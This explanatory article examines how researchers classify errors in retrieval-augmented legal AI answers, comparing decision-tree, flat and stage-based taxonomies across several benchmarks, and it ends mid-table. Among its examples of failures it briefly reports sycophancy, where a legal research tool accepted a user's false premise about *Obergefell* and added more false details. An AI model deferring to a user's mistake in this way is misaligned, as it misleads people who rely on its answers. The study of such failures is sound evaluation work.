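# Error taxonomies for grading long-form legal answers from retrieval-augmented AI systems

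## What does an error taxonomy add to a score for a legal answer?

An error taxonomy sorts wrong answers by what went wrong. Legal AI researchers apply such taxonomies to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which search a body of law and then write a long answer from what they find. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the dominant sellers of legal databases in the United States, launched RAG research assistants between October 2023 and January 2024, and both promoted RAG as a remedy for invented case law. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) assembled 202 legal questions to test that claim in *Hallucination-Free?*, and first had to define what would count as a failure.

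The simplest rating for a retrieval-augmented legal AI system is an accuracy score, the share of test questions it answers correctly. An error taxonomy adds a reason for each failure, which gives developers some idea of which part of the system to repair. It can also identify answers that reach the right conclusion without usable legal authority, which an accuracy score counts as correct.

### How a RAG system answers a legal question

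Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into passages short enough that a search can return the relevant part of a judgment rather than all of it. Butler and Butler (2026) built the test collection for *Legal RAG Bench* from the Criminal Charge Book, a reference work on criminal law and procedure in the Australian state of Victoria. They split the book by chapter and subchapter, then divided any sections that were still too long until no passage exceeded 512 tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text). This produced 4,876 passages.

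Retrieval depends heavily on where documents are split into passages. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The sentence that answers it was in a passage that mentioned only "the country", and the search ranked that passage too low to return it. The same can happen with a statute when a split separates a term's definition from the section that uses the term. Longer passages reduce the risk, but they mix topics, and the irrelevant material can mislead the model that writes the answer.

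The retriever ranks passages against the question and returns the top few. Older retrievers count shared keywords. Others use an embedding model to turn the question and each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then select the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Some systems add a reranker, a second model that compares the question with each candidate passage and reorders the candidates. Passages the reranker places too low don't reach the last step.

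In that last step, the generator, a language model, receives the question and the remaining passages and writes the answer. Magesh and colleagues liken this to an open-book exam. A RAG system can look up *Brown v. Board of Education* and copy the year, instead of relying on what the model learned in training. But the design doesn't force the generator to use the passages. If its training data contained far more text about a general rule than about the exception in the retrieved passage, it may state the general rule instead.

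### Why long legal answers are hard to grade

Some benchmarks avoid the difficulty by asking multiple-choice questions. Butler and Butler object that lawyers do not ask questions in that form, and that a system can choose the correct answer without having any basis for it. An answer of several paragraphs, however, gives the grader many statements to check, and any of them can be false. If each statement has a 98 percent chance of being right and the errors are independent, an answer of ten statements has about an 18 percent chance of containing at least one error, and an answer of thirty has about a 45 percent chance. A system can therefore score worse under a strict grader just by writing more.

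Citations add to the grader's work. Besides confirming that the cited case exists, the grader has to open it, find out what the court decided, and check whether the decision supports the sentence that cites it.

A legal answer can also rely on law from the wrong jurisdiction or law that is out of date. For example, Magesh and colleagues asked whether the Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers in the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, to accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. An answer may describe a ruling from another circuit accurately and still not answer that question. Until 2022, courts used the "undue burden" test to decide whether abortion restrictions were constitutional. The Supreme Court abandoned that test in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, but the older opinions that apply it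 are still in the databases, and nothing in their wording shows that it is obsolete. Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the grading in *CanLegalRAGBench*, their set of 532 questions on Canadian case law, largely leaves out the date of a case and the rank of the court that decided it.

Many legal questions also have more than one defensible answer. In *Gaps or Hallucinations?*, Hou, Jurayj and colleagues (2024) compared paragraphs written by language models with those judges wrote at the same point in real opinions, and argue that a difference between the two is not in itself an error. Lawyers can write an acceptable analysis in many ways, and the most senior judges disagree about what the law is, as the separate opinions in *Dobbs* show. Zhao and colleagues point out that a question may have more relevant cases than any lawyer would read, and that a few may be enough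 for a sound answer. A grader with a fixed list of approved cases will mark down a system that found other good ones.

All this makes grading slow. Zhao and colleagues expected their legal annotators to spend less time checking retrieved documents than they would researching and writing answers themselves, but the checking took longer.

### Three judgements and the materials they need

One way to make the task manageable is to replace the overall verdict with separate yes-or-no judgements. Butler and Butler use three.

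| Judgement | The grader's question | What the grader compares |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Is the answer right? | The system's answer with a reference answer |
| Groundedness | Do the retrieved passages support the answer? | The system's answer with the passages that the retriever returned |
| Retrieval of the labelled passage | Did the retriever return the passage that the benchmark's authors marked as supporting the right answer? | The returned passages with the labelled passage |

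Someone has to prepare the reference answer and the labelled passage in advance. Butler and Butler drew passages at random from their collection and wrote a question for each, 100 in all. They tried to write questions that only the chosen passage would answer, in words as different from the passage's own as they could. Legal experts then wrote the reference answers. Grading also requires a person or a judge model, which is a language model that marks another model's answers. Butler and Butler used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the judge, whereas Magesh and colleagues marked every answer by hand.

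Studies test for correctness differently. Butler and Butler count an answer as correct if it entails the reference answer, meaning that everything in the reference answer follows from it. Magesh and colleagues count an answer as correct if it is factually accurate and relevant, so any false statement makes it incorrect, but an accurate answer to only part of the question still passes. If the reference answer consists of a rule and an exception, an answer that gives only the rule passes Magesh and colleagues' test but fails Butler and Butler's. An answer that gives both but adds a false statement about something else fails Magesh and colleagues' test but passes Butler and Butler's on a literal reading of entailment.

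Butler and Butler call an answer grounded if it is faithful to the retrieved text, whether or not it is true. An answer that accurately reports an overruled case is grounded if the retriever returned that case. Magesh and colleagues use the word for a stricter standard, legal groundedness, which requires citations to applicable authority. To judge groundedness in Butler and Butler's sense, a grader must know what text the generator received, and outsiders often do not know this about commercial products. Magesh and colleagues could see which documents each legal research tool had retrieved but not which parts the model received, and they based their grading on the citations in the finished answer.

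The judgement about the labelled passage depends only on the question and the retriever, not the answer. Two systems that use the same retriever with the same settings therefore get the same mark, even if their generators differ. A "no" is also weaker evidence than it seems, because another passage in the collection may have supported the answer just as well.

### Four answers to one question

Magesh and colleagues illustrate their grading with a single question: "Does the Constitution protect a right to same sex marriage?" Under the US Constitution, the answer has been yes since the Supreme Court decided *Obergefell v. Hodges* in 2015. Like any other answer, this one needs a date. The Advocate's *Marriage equality turns 11 as conservatives renew their attacks* (2026) reported that *Obergefell* still stood in June 2026, after a failed bid to overturn it. Rohn's *Yes, They're Coming for Marriage*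 (October 2026) described same-sex marriage as secure under federal law but noted a related case on its way to the Court.

Here are four answers that a system might give, adapted from the ones that Magesh and colleagues made up for the purpose.

| Answer | Conclusion | What a lawyer finds on checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges* | Right | The decision that settled the point |
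| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona* | Right | A 1966 decision about police interrogation |
| Yes, with no citation | Right | Nothing to look up |
| No, there is no such right | Wrong | Nothing to look up, and a Supreme Court decision to the contrary |

If accuracy means a right conclusion, these four answers score 75 percent. The *Obergefell* answer, the *Miranda* answer and the uncited answer count equally toward that score, although only the first is of much use to a lawyer who must cite authority to a court. The *Miranda* answer is arguably worse than the uncited one, because its citation makes readers more likely to trust it. Magesh and colleagues classify the *Miranda* answer as a hallucination and the uncited answer as merely incomplete.

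Butler and Butler go further, arguing that whether a legal conclusion can be verified often matters as much as whether it is true, if not more. They reason that a reader can expose a false conclusion if its evidence is attached, but nobody can prove a true one that is unverifiable. This seems too strong for the uncited answer above, which any American lawyer could confirm in a minute. It is much more persuasive for an obscure deadline in bankruptcy procedure, where confirming a bare assertion means repeating the research. The harm from a missing or misleading citation depends on how well the reader already knows the field.

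The score is just as unhelpful for deciding what to repair. The retriever may have returned only a 2014 ruling in which the Sixth Circuit upheld state bans on same-sex marriage, which *Obergefell* reversed, and the generator may have summarised it accurately. In that case the developer should work on the retriever, because a better generator would probably change little. Or the retriever may have returned the key part of the majority opinion, and the generator misread it. Or the generator may have received a paragraph from one of the four dissents in *Obergefell* without the word "dissenting", which had ended up in a different passage. The developer should then look first at how the software splits documents. All three failures produce the same wrong sentence and the same score of zero. To tell them apart, the grader needs the retrieved passages as well as the answer.

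A model can reach the right decision through flawed legal reasoning, and a yes-or-no accuracy score misses the flaw. The rubric in *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for German law, grades subsumption, the step in which a lawyer fits the facts of a case to a legal norm, separately from the final decision, so the grades can show flawed subsumption even when the decision is right.

### Flat lists and hierarchies

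A flat taxonomy lists error types at a single level. Magesh and colleagues use one for the causes of the failures they saw: poor retrieval, inapplicable authority, faulty reasoning, and sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with a user who is mistaken. *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), a study of language models on Vietnamese legal texts, uses nine categories, from simple omissions to complex reasoning flaws, refined with legal experts from Hanoi Open University. A flat list can allow several labels for one answer, as Magesh and colleagues' does. That suits answers that fail for more than one reason, but the percentages for the different causes can then add up to more than 100, and the list doesn't show which fault to deal with first.

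Hierarchical taxonomies come in two forms. In one, the grader makes the checks in a fixed order and stops once the label is settled. Butler and Butler's three-way decision tree, for example, checks groundedness first, then correctness, then the labelled passage. Every failed answer gets exactly one label, so the labels' shares of failures sum to 100%. However, the label can depend on the order of the checks. If the retriever missed *Obergefell* and the generator, lacking that case, invented one denying the right to same-sex marriage, a flat list could record both faults. Butler and Butler's tree would label the answer a hallucination, by which they mean that the generator invented facts absent from the retrieved passages. A tree that checked the retriever first would label the same answer a retrieval error.

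The other form divides broad classes into narrower ones. Leung and colleagues group sixteen types of error under the four stages of a RAG system (splitting, retrieval, reranking and generation). Their software checks in a fixed order, first identifying the stage responsible and then picking a type within it. This grouping lets a grader stop at the broad class when the evidence does not support a narrower one. Hou and colleagues also use a branching scheme, but it classifies differences from a human-written paragraph, which they call gaps. One branch covers text that misrepresents its sources or cites cases that do not exist. Another covers paragraphs that only organise the cited cases differently from the judge, and a paragraph with no other kind of gap counts as acceptable.

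## How does a decision tree turn three yes-or-no judgements into one error label?

Butler and Butler's decision tree takes the marks for groundedness (g), correctness (c) and retrieval of the labelled passage (r) in that order, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. It defines three errors:

- hallucination: g = 0
- retrieval error: g = 1, c = 0, r = 0
- reasoning error: g = 1, c = 0, r = 1

An answer that is grounded and correct has no error, whatever the retriever returned. These rules cover all eight combinations of the three yes-or-no judgements.

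| g | c | r | Label | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Hallucination | The search missed, and the generator made up a wrong answer |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Hallucination | The search succeeded, but the generator wrote something wrong that no passage supports |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Hallucination | The search missed, and the generator answered correctly from its training |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Hallucination | The search succeeded and the answer is right, but part of it has no support in the passages |
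| 1 | 0 | 0 | Retrieval error | The generator accurately reported passages that didn't settle the question |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Reasoning error | The generator had the labelled passage, stayed within the retrieved text and still got the answer wrong |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | None | Another passage supported the right answer |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | None | Everything worked |

Four of the eight combinations of judgements are labelled hallucinations, and in two of those the answer is right. The retrieval judgement, r, affects the label only when the answer is grounded and wrong, which covers two combinations.

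### The 600 answers

Butler and Butler based their 100 questions on hypothetical situations. In Isaacus' *Legal RAG Bench (MLEB version)*, an edition of the data for testing retrievers alone, every question has exactly one labelled passage. Five passages are labelled for two questions each, so there are 95 distinct labelled passages.

Butler and Butler tested three retrievers: Google's Gemini Embedding 001, OpenAI's Text Embedding 3 Large and Kanon 2 Embedder, which is made by Isaacus, the company they founded. They ran each retriever with two generators, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, so each question got six answers. In their released code, the retriever returns five passages per question, and r is 1 if the labelled passage is among them. The published results date from 20 February 2026, and newer models have since replaced both generators.

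### Why groundedness comes first

Butler and Butler deliberately put hallucination ahead of retrieval failure because they give weight to verifiability, an argument based on the danger to the reader. But "retrieval error" and "reasoning error" name causes, and a developer will take them as advice on what to repair. The tree sorts failures partly by danger and partly by cause, and most of the problems with its labels come from mixing the two.

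They also don't count a missed passage as an error when the answer is correct and grounded, meaning it relies only on the retrieved text. They reason that the retrieved text was probably relevant in such cases, even though it didn't include the passage they had labelled.

Correct, grounded answers seem to be common even when the retriever misses the labelled passage. Of 100 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro with Text Embedding 3 Large gave correct answers to 77 and grounded answers to 96, so at least 73 answers were both. The retriever returned the labelled passage for only 52 questions, so at least 21 answers were correct and grounded without it. A rule that penalised every missed passage would have marked all of these as failures.

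*RAG-X* (2026), a stricter scheme for medical question answering, sorts responses into four groups according to whether the retriever found the answer and whether the generator kept to the retrieved text. A correct response counts as a hallucination, or "lucky guess", if the retriever failed to find the answer. That group includes responses presented as based on passages that are actually irrelevant.

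The harsher rule makes sense if the retrieval test recognises every passage sufficient to answer the question. With only one labelled passage per question, it would mark good searches as failures, so Butler and Butler's choice seems right for their data. But their choice depends heavily on the groundedness mark. A generator may reproduce a legal rule from its training data and cite a loosely related passage. If the judge model accepts that passage as support, the answer is counted as a success even though it didn't come from the retrieved text.

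### When an invented answer follows a failed search

The order of the checks matters most for answers with two faults, such as the one where the search missed *Obergefell* and the system then invented a case. The tree's label doesn't record the failed search. Yet Butler and Butler themselves conclude that retrieval failures trigger many of the errors that people attribute to hallucination in legal RAG systems.

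GPT-5.2 with Gemini Embedding 001 had the lowest correctness and groundedness of the six combinations. It was correct on 73 questions and grounded on 82, and the retriever returned the labelled passage for 53. With these scores, the order in which the tree checks the three judgements could make a large difference to the error labels.

Of the 100 answers, 82 were grounded, so the other 18 are hallucinations. Retrieval and reasoning errors are the answers that were grounded but wrong. There were 27 wrong answers, so these two labels together cover between 9 answers, if all 18 ungrounded answers were wrong, and 27, if all 18 were right. Adding the 18 hallucinations gives a total of 27 to 45 errors.

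The averages also don't show how many of the remaining wrong answers are retrieval errors and how many are reasoning errors. The retriever missed the labelled passage on 47 questions and found it on 53, so the grounded wrong answers could all be retrieval errors or all be reasoning errors. Finding the split requires checking the individual answers. Butler and Butler's code writes a row for each answer, with the judge's two verdicts and a field that records whether the labelled passage reached the generator.

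Suppose a grader checked retrieval first, and called any failed answer a retrieval error if the labelled passage was missing. Anywhere from none to all of the 18 hallucinations would become retrieval errors. The averages allow the extreme case in which all 18 ungrounded answers were wrong and all 27 wrong answers followed a missed passage. Butler and Butler's tree would then report 18 hallucinations and 9 retrieval errors, while the retrieval-first grader would report 27 retrieval errors and no hallucinations. A developer would probably start with the generator after seeing only the tree's totals, but with the retriever after seeing only the other grader's.

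Comparing the retrievers gives some idea of which extreme is nearer the truth. With Kanon 2 Embedder, which found the labelled passage for 86 questions, GPT-5.2 gave 3 ungrounded answers instead of 18. The questions and the generator were the same, so most of the 18 were probably related to the passages. But whether the retriever found the labelled passage can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 gave 13 ungrounded answers with Text Embedding 3 Large, which found one fewer labelled passage than Gemini Embedding 001.

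This kind of evidence comes from swapping components, not from labelling answers. In *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, Kim and Lee (2025) relied on it entirely. They tested twelve combinations of retrieval method, reranker and generator on 1,039 questions that Korean citizens had sent to the finance ministry. They then used logistic regression, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, to relate answer accuracy to measures of retrieval and ranking quality. Butler and Butler describe their work as the first full factorial experiment on the retrieval accuracy, correctness and groundedness of legal RAG systems. Kim and Lee had already tested every combination of their components, so that claim is defensible only because they didn't grade groundedness. A regression can associate a component with more errors overall, but it can't identify what caused the error in a particular answer.

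There is still a case for checking groundedness first. A retrieval-first tree would hide how often the generator invents a rule after a failed search, when it could have said that the passages didn't settle the question. A law firm would want to know that before buying the system. Either order discards information the grader already has. Publishing the counts for all eight combinations of judgements would avoid having to choose an order, and would take one small table per system.

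### How little counts as a reasoning error

The tree usually labels a misreading of a holding (the point of law that a court decided) as hallucination, although most lawyers would call it a mistake of reasoning. For example, if the passage reports that the court allowed the appeal and the answer says that the court dismissed it, the passage doesn't support the answer, so the grader marks g = 0 and the label is hallucination.

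Butler and Butler's formulas don't match their verbal definitions of hallucination and reasoning error. They describe a hallucination as an answer in which the generator "invents facts", but their formula includes any answer that the passages don't support. They describe a reasoning error as any incorrect answer given despite a relevant passage, but their formula includes only those that are grounded. As a result, the formulas classify misreadings as hallucinations instead of reasoning errors.

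If only the labelled passage can answer a question, as Butler and Butler intended, an answer that contradicts the reference answer generally contradicts that passage too. Such an answer can be grounded, and so count as a reasoning error, only if one of the other four passages supports it or the judge overlooks the conflict. Apart from those cases, reasoning errors are mainly answers that are accurate but leave out something the reference answer requires, or that address a related question instead.

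Leung and colleagues give an example of that last kind from DragonBall, a test collection that includes court judgments. The system was asked for the facts of M. Harris's crimes. It replied, accurately, that Harris was guilty of homicide and had received a life sentence. The reference answer was that Harris had killed her business partner by tampering with the brakes. If the labelled passage was among those retrieved, this would be a reasoning error under the tree.

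In another of their examples, the question asked what sentences two defendants, Q. Ruiz and M. Ward, had received. The generator mixed up facts about the two and reported Ruiz's right to appeal instead of the five-year sentence. Leung and colleagues call this error misinterpretation. Under Butler and Butler's tree, a judge who found that the passages didn't support the statement would have to label it a hallucination.

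Such cases may be common. Leung and colleagues' software classified errors on the English part of DragonBall and attributed 272 of them to the generator. It labelled 178 of those as misinterpretation and only 34 as fabricated content. DragonBall also covers finance and medicine, so the proportions may not hold for law. If they do, a high hallucination rate under Butler and Butler's tree could come largely from misinterpretation, which may need a different remedy from fabrication.

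Errors in applying law to facts are harder still to classify. Suppose a passage lists the elements of an offence, and the generator states them accurately but wrongly concludes that the accused in the hypothetical, whom no passage mentions, satisfied every one. A judge who checks only the statements of law will find the answer grounded, so the tree labels it a reasoning error. A judge who also expects the passages to support the conclusion will find it ungrounded, so the tree labels it a hallucination. The single mark for groundedness doesn't show which part of the answer lacked support.

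### Where refusals go

A generator can also reply that the passages don't answer the question. Every question in Butler and Butler's set has an answer in the collection, and a refusal can't entail that answer, so c = 0. The value of g is harder to decide.

If the search missed the labelled passage, the refusal is a true statement about the five retrieved passages. A judge could reasonably call it grounded, and the label would be retrieval error, which seems fair. But a judge who looks for a passage that supports the refusal will find none, and the label would then be hallucination, although the generator invented nothing. If the search retrieved the labelled passage but the generator overlooked it, the refusal is false, and the judge has to choose between hallucination and reasoning error.

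The definitions don't specify which reading is right. In Butler and Butler's code, the judge returns a verdict on correctness, a verdict on groundedness and an explanation, with no separate field for refusals. Every refusal therefore gets one of the ordinary labels, depending on how the judge interprets groundedness.

Other schemes address this explicitly. Under the grading prompt in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), the judge must mark an answer as incorrect if it gives no clear conclusion. For example, "It depends on the facts" fails when the authoritative answer is "yes, if the claimant files within thirty days". The judge must not consider groundedness at that point, so it can't raise or lower the mark for a refusal.

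*RAG-X* has a class called "correct rejection" for cases in which the retriever failed and the generator rightly didn't follow the irrelevant text. Leung and colleagues include questions whose reference answer is "Unable to answer", and treat a failure to abstain as a separate error. A separate label for such cases seems worthwhile in legal work, because an invented rule can end up in advice to a client, while a refusal takes up some of the lawyer's time.

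### Blaming the earliest faulty stage

Leung and colleagues used a different rule when they labelled errors by hand, and the two rules often give the same answer different labels. For each wrong answer, they looked for the earliest stage that had gone wrong, in the order splitting, retrieval, reranking and generation, because an early fault tends to produce later ones. They examined 406 answers that their software had marked as wrong and confirmed that 377 were wrong.

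| What happened | Butler and Butler's tree | Earliest faulty stage |
|---|---|---|
| The search missed the labelled passage and the generator invented a wrong rule | Hallucination | Retrieval |
| The search missed it and the generator accurately reported an unhelpful passage | Retrieval error | Retrieval |
| A bad split hid the key sentence from the search, and the generator accurately reported something else | Retrieval error | Splitting |
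| The search found the passage and the generator misread it | Hallucination | Generation |
| The search found the passage and the generator left out an exception | Reasoning error | Generation |
| The generator gave the right answer from its training, without support | Hallucination | No label |

The last row differs because Leung and colleagues classify only wrong answers. Their scheme misses correct answers that lack support, which Butler and Butler think a legal test must detect.

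Rerankers add a further complication, which didn't arise in Butler and Butler's test because they used none. In one of Leung and colleagues' examples, the question was whether H. Price or G. Torres had received the longer sentence. The retriever found the passage giving Price's eight-year sentence, but the reranker placed it too low to reach the generator. The generator received only the information about Torres's four-year sentence and wrongly named Torres.

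The value of r here depends on whether "retrieved" means that the search found the passage or that the generator received it. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses "retrieval failure" when the search returns nothing from the right source, and "packing failure" when the evidence doesn't make it into the text given to the generator. An error counts as a generation failure only if the evidence reached the generator.

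Applying the earliest-stage rule by hand requires someone who understands every stage, and Leung and colleagues did all of the labelling themselves. Their automatic version works in nearly the opposite order. The software first measures what share of the relevant passages reached the generator. If the share is above a threshold, it attributes the error to the generator. Otherwise, it checks whether relevant passages disappeared during reranking. If they did, it attributes the error to reranking. If they didn't, a language model checks whether the key concepts in the question appear in the relevant passages. If any concepts are missing, the software attributes the error to bad splitting, and if none are, to the retriever.

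The software and the annotators assigned the same stage to 57.8 percent of the confirmed errors. The software moved more errors from retrieval to the generator than the reverse. It assigned 40 of the annotators' 161 retrieval errors to the generator, and 21 of their 93 generator errors to retrieval. The threshold may explain part of this difference. If a question needs three passages and the generator receives two, the software may classify the two as sufficient, while an annotator who checks retrieval first will see that a passage is missing and label the error as a retrieval error.

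Labelling an error by its earliest fault can mislead, because that fault may not have caused the wrong answer. For example, a retriever may miss the labelled passage on a question that the generator would have got wrong even with that passage. The annotator would record a retrieval error, and the developer could then improve the retriever without getting any more answers right.

### Rerunning the generator with the right passage

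A more direct way to test whether retrieval caused the error is to give the generator the labelled passage and ask the same question again. If the new answer is right and grounded, better retrieval would probably have prevented the error. If the answer is still wrong, the generator has a problem that no retriever can fix. Butler and Butler's dataset is well suited to this test because it already has a labelled passage for each of the 18 ungrounded answers from GPT-5.2 and Gemini Embedding 001.

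If the tester replaces all five retrieved passages with the labelled one, the generator gains the right text but also loses four possible distractions, and either change could improve the answer. Adding the labelled passage to the original five keeps the distractions in place. Butler and Butler warn that the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, even with the randomness setting at zero. A fair test therefore also repeats the original condition, several times if possible, to see how often the answer changes by itself.

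*EvalMem* (2026) applies the idea to long-term memory systems, which retrieve from records of earlier interactions. It compares the system's actual answer with one written from a minimal set of perfect evidence, to separate search or storage faults from generation faults. It then divides generation faults into ignoring the evidence, reasoning badly from it and hallucinating. An answer that is unsupported even with perfect evidence is a much clearer case of hallucination than one that follows a failed search.

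In law, researchers have mostly run the test on whole benchmarks and compared average scores. *GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) uses 81 practice cases in German public law, each of which requires a full written legal opinion. The reference solutions average 7,080 words and cite about 52 different statutory provisions, while the facts given to the candidate cite about 4. Three judge models scored the opinions from 0 to 100 against the reference solutions.

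With ordinary retrieval, the best search found about 24 percent of the provisions cited in the reference solutions. No search setting raised any model's score by more than 4.1 points, and three of the seven models did not improve significantly with any setting. Zubaer and colleagues then supplied the cited statutes directly, which raised coverage of the cited provisions to 91 percent. All seven models improved, but only by 2 to 6 points.

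Failed searches account for a small part of the shortfall on these tasks, even though the searches missed at least three quarters of the cited provisions. A German legal opinion requires the writer to spot the issues, choose among dozens of provisions and apply each one to the facts, and a writer can fail at all of that even with access to every statute. The result may not hold for Butler and Butler's questions, where one passage is supposed to contain the whole answer.

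The supplied text also has to be the right version of the law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on questions from Thai court decisions under three conditions: from memory, with a search tool, and with the sections the court had relied on. In one case, an insured woman died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The Supreme Court refused the claim in 2014 because the relevant section didn't list siblings among the heirs, but an amendment in 2015 added them. The same model gave the court's answer when supplied with the old text, but found in the sister's favour when supplied with the amended text.

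If a benchmark identified its labelled passages by section number alone, a retriever that returned the 2015 text would get r = 1, and a generator that read that text faithfully would give a grounded but incorrect answer. Butler and Butler's tree would label that a reasoning error, although the generator had reasoned correctly from the wrong text. Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured the average effect of such mix-ups on 13 open-weight models. Reading the current text lowered scores by 0.45 on a ten-point scale where an amendment had changed the rule, but didn't lower them where it had changed only the wording.

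Testers can supply passages only to a system whose internals they can access, which usually rules out commercial research tools. Systems that search several times before answering are also hard to test, because each search can fail separately and a later search can make up for an earlier failure. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) therefore records every query and the evidence it returned, so that a tester can restart the system from any point. In one intervention, the tester deletes the evidence from a single search and lets the system continue. If the system still answers correctly, that search failed without causing an error. If a later step then goes wrong for an unrelated reason, a grader who blames the earliest fault will blame the wrong step.

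## What counts as a hallucination when the answer cites real law?

Buyers of a commercial legal research tool see a finished answer and its citations, most of which lead to real documents, but they can't rerun the tool's generator with better passages. Magesh and colleagues defined hallucination for that situation. Their definition covers far more than invented cases, and it conflicts with Butler and Butler's, since each includes answers that the other leaves out.

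### From wrong answers to misleading citations

The definition grew out of an earlier study with several of the same authors. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, put questions about randomly chosen US federal cases to four general-purpose language models that had no search component. They asked, for example, which court had decided a case, or whether an appeal court had affirmed the decision below. For nine of their fourteen types of question they had the answers on file, and a response that differed from the answer on file was a hallucination. The hallucination rate over N questions was

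π = (1/N) Σ 1[response ≠ known answer]

where the bracket is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. A model that declined to answer also scored 0, on the theory that it can't hallucinate while abstaining.

The other five types of question, such as those about a case's central holding, had no answer on file. Dahl and colleagues asked the model each of these questions twice, with some randomness in its output, and used GPT-4 to check for contradictions. At least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong, so the share of contradictions gives a minimum hallucination rate. On the questions with answers on file, the late-2023 version of GPT-4 hallucinated 58 percent of the time and Llama 2 88 percent.

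They also distinguished between responses that conflict with the prompt, with the model's training data and with the facts of the world. They measured only conflicts with the facts, and warned that reducing one kind of hallucination can increase another. If the prompt contains a false statement, a response that is faithful to the prompt will be factually wrong. In a RAG system the retrieved passages are part of the prompt, so this happens whenever the retriever returns a case that is no longer good law and the generator reports it accurately.

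The answer that cited *Miranda* for same-sex marriage also passes a comparison with a known answer, because its conclusion is right. Magesh and colleagues therefore replaced this single test with two, one for correctness and one for groundedness.

### The outcome labels

The grader first marks an answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. One false statement makes the answer incorrect, even if it doesn't affect the conclusion. Refusals include answers that are accurate but irrelevant. The grader then judges groundedness, but only for correct answers.

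| Correctness | Groundedness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Grounded: applicable sources support the key statements | Accurate |
| Correct | Ungrounded: a key statement has no citation | Incomplete |
| Correct | Misgrounded: a cited source doesn't support the statement or doesn't apply | Hallucinated |
| Incorrect | Not judged | Hallucinated |
| Refusal | Not judged | Incomplete |

An uncited answer does not count as a hallucination, because it makes no false assertion and only lacks the authority the reader needs. If an answer has one uncited statement and one badly cited statement, the grader gives it the more serious label, misgrounded.

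The written instructions for graders cover some less obvious cases. A source that merely cites the applicable authority is good enough. If a question rests on a false premise, "I cannot find any information on this topic" counts as correct, but "I cannot provide you with any information on this topic" counts as a refusal. On the ten questions that asked for a formatted case citation, a missing court name or a year off by one made the answer incorrect, and therefore a hallucination. Few lawyers would call a missing court name a hallucination, but ten questions out of 202 can't change the overall rates much.

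A bigger limitation is that grading stops once an answer is marked incorrect. The labels then don't show whether the system accurately reported a bad source or misread a good one, so they aren't enough on their own to calculate a hallucination rate under another definition.

### Groundedness in law and in computing

In computer science, groundedness means faithfulness to the retrieved text, as it does in Butler and Butler's decision tree. Magesh and colleagues chose a different definition because they were assessing the retriever and the generator together, in a legal setting. Under their definition, an answer that cites a case from the wrong jurisdiction is misgrounded even if it describes the case accurately.

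One of their examples, from LexisNexis's research assistant Lexis+ AI, shows how much the two senses can differ. The tool wrote that a new Missouri law had made unauthorised sleeping and camping on state-owned land a misdemeanour, and cited *Byrd v. State*. The opinion does describe that law, but the Missouri Supreme Court struck it down in the same opinion. If the generator received only the part that describes the law, its answer was grounded, in the computing sense. A lawyer who relied on that answer would still be citing *Byrd* for a law that is no longer valid.

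Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that legal groundedness may lie on a spectrum, since an overruled case can still give a lawyer a useful starting point. They nevertheless graded citations to overruled cases as misgrounded.

### Four contributing causes

By comparing each tool's list of retrieved documents with its answer, Magesh and colleagues identified four causes of hallucination:

- Naive retrieval means that the search missed the most relevant sources available. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in prosecutions for morally wrongful acts, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term that sounds similar.
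- Inapplicable authority means that the answer cites or discusses a document that doesn't govern the question, because it comes from the wrong court or jurisdiction, concerns the wrong statute, or has lost its force. Asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, Lexis+ AI described a case about deadlines in the tax court.
- A reasoning error is an elementary mistake of reasoning or fact, often made with relevant text at hand. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, a Thomson Reuters product, wrote that a court had recognised users' intellectual property rights in the virtual world Second Life. The passage it cited was describing an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran Second Life.
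- Sycophancy means that the model went along with a user's mistake. In a trial run, a user's question wrongly assumed that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had not joined the decision in *Obergefell*. Thomson Reuters's other tool, Ask Practical Law AI, didn't correct this and added more false information about the case.

The causes can overlap. If a search returns a tax case for a bankruptcy question, the error is both poor retrieval and inapplicable authority. One answer from Lexis+ AI arguably involves all four causes. Magesh and colleagues asked the tool for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that the search probably found because the plaintiff's name was William Luther. It attributed the opinion to Wilgarten, then implied in the next sentence that a Judge Ellis had written it. Judge Brinkema actually wrote the opinion.

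Even where a single cause seems likely, an outsider often can't confirm it. In the bankruptcy example, the excerpt given to the generator may have left out the detail showing that the case was about tax, or the generator may have failed to use that detail. Magesh and colleagues could not tell which had happened because they could not see the excerpts. A developer would fix the first problem by changing how the software selects excerpts and the second by changing the generator.

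### The same answers under both schemes

The table applies both schemes to five answers. It assumes that a grader using Butler and Butler's tree can see the retrieved passages.

| Answer | Magesh and colleagues | Butler and Butler |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with no citation and no support in the passages | Incomplete (ungrounded) | Hallucination |
| Right, but cites an irrelevant case | Hallucinated (misgrounded) | No error if another retrieved passage supports the conclusion and the judge overlooks the citation; otherwise hallucination |
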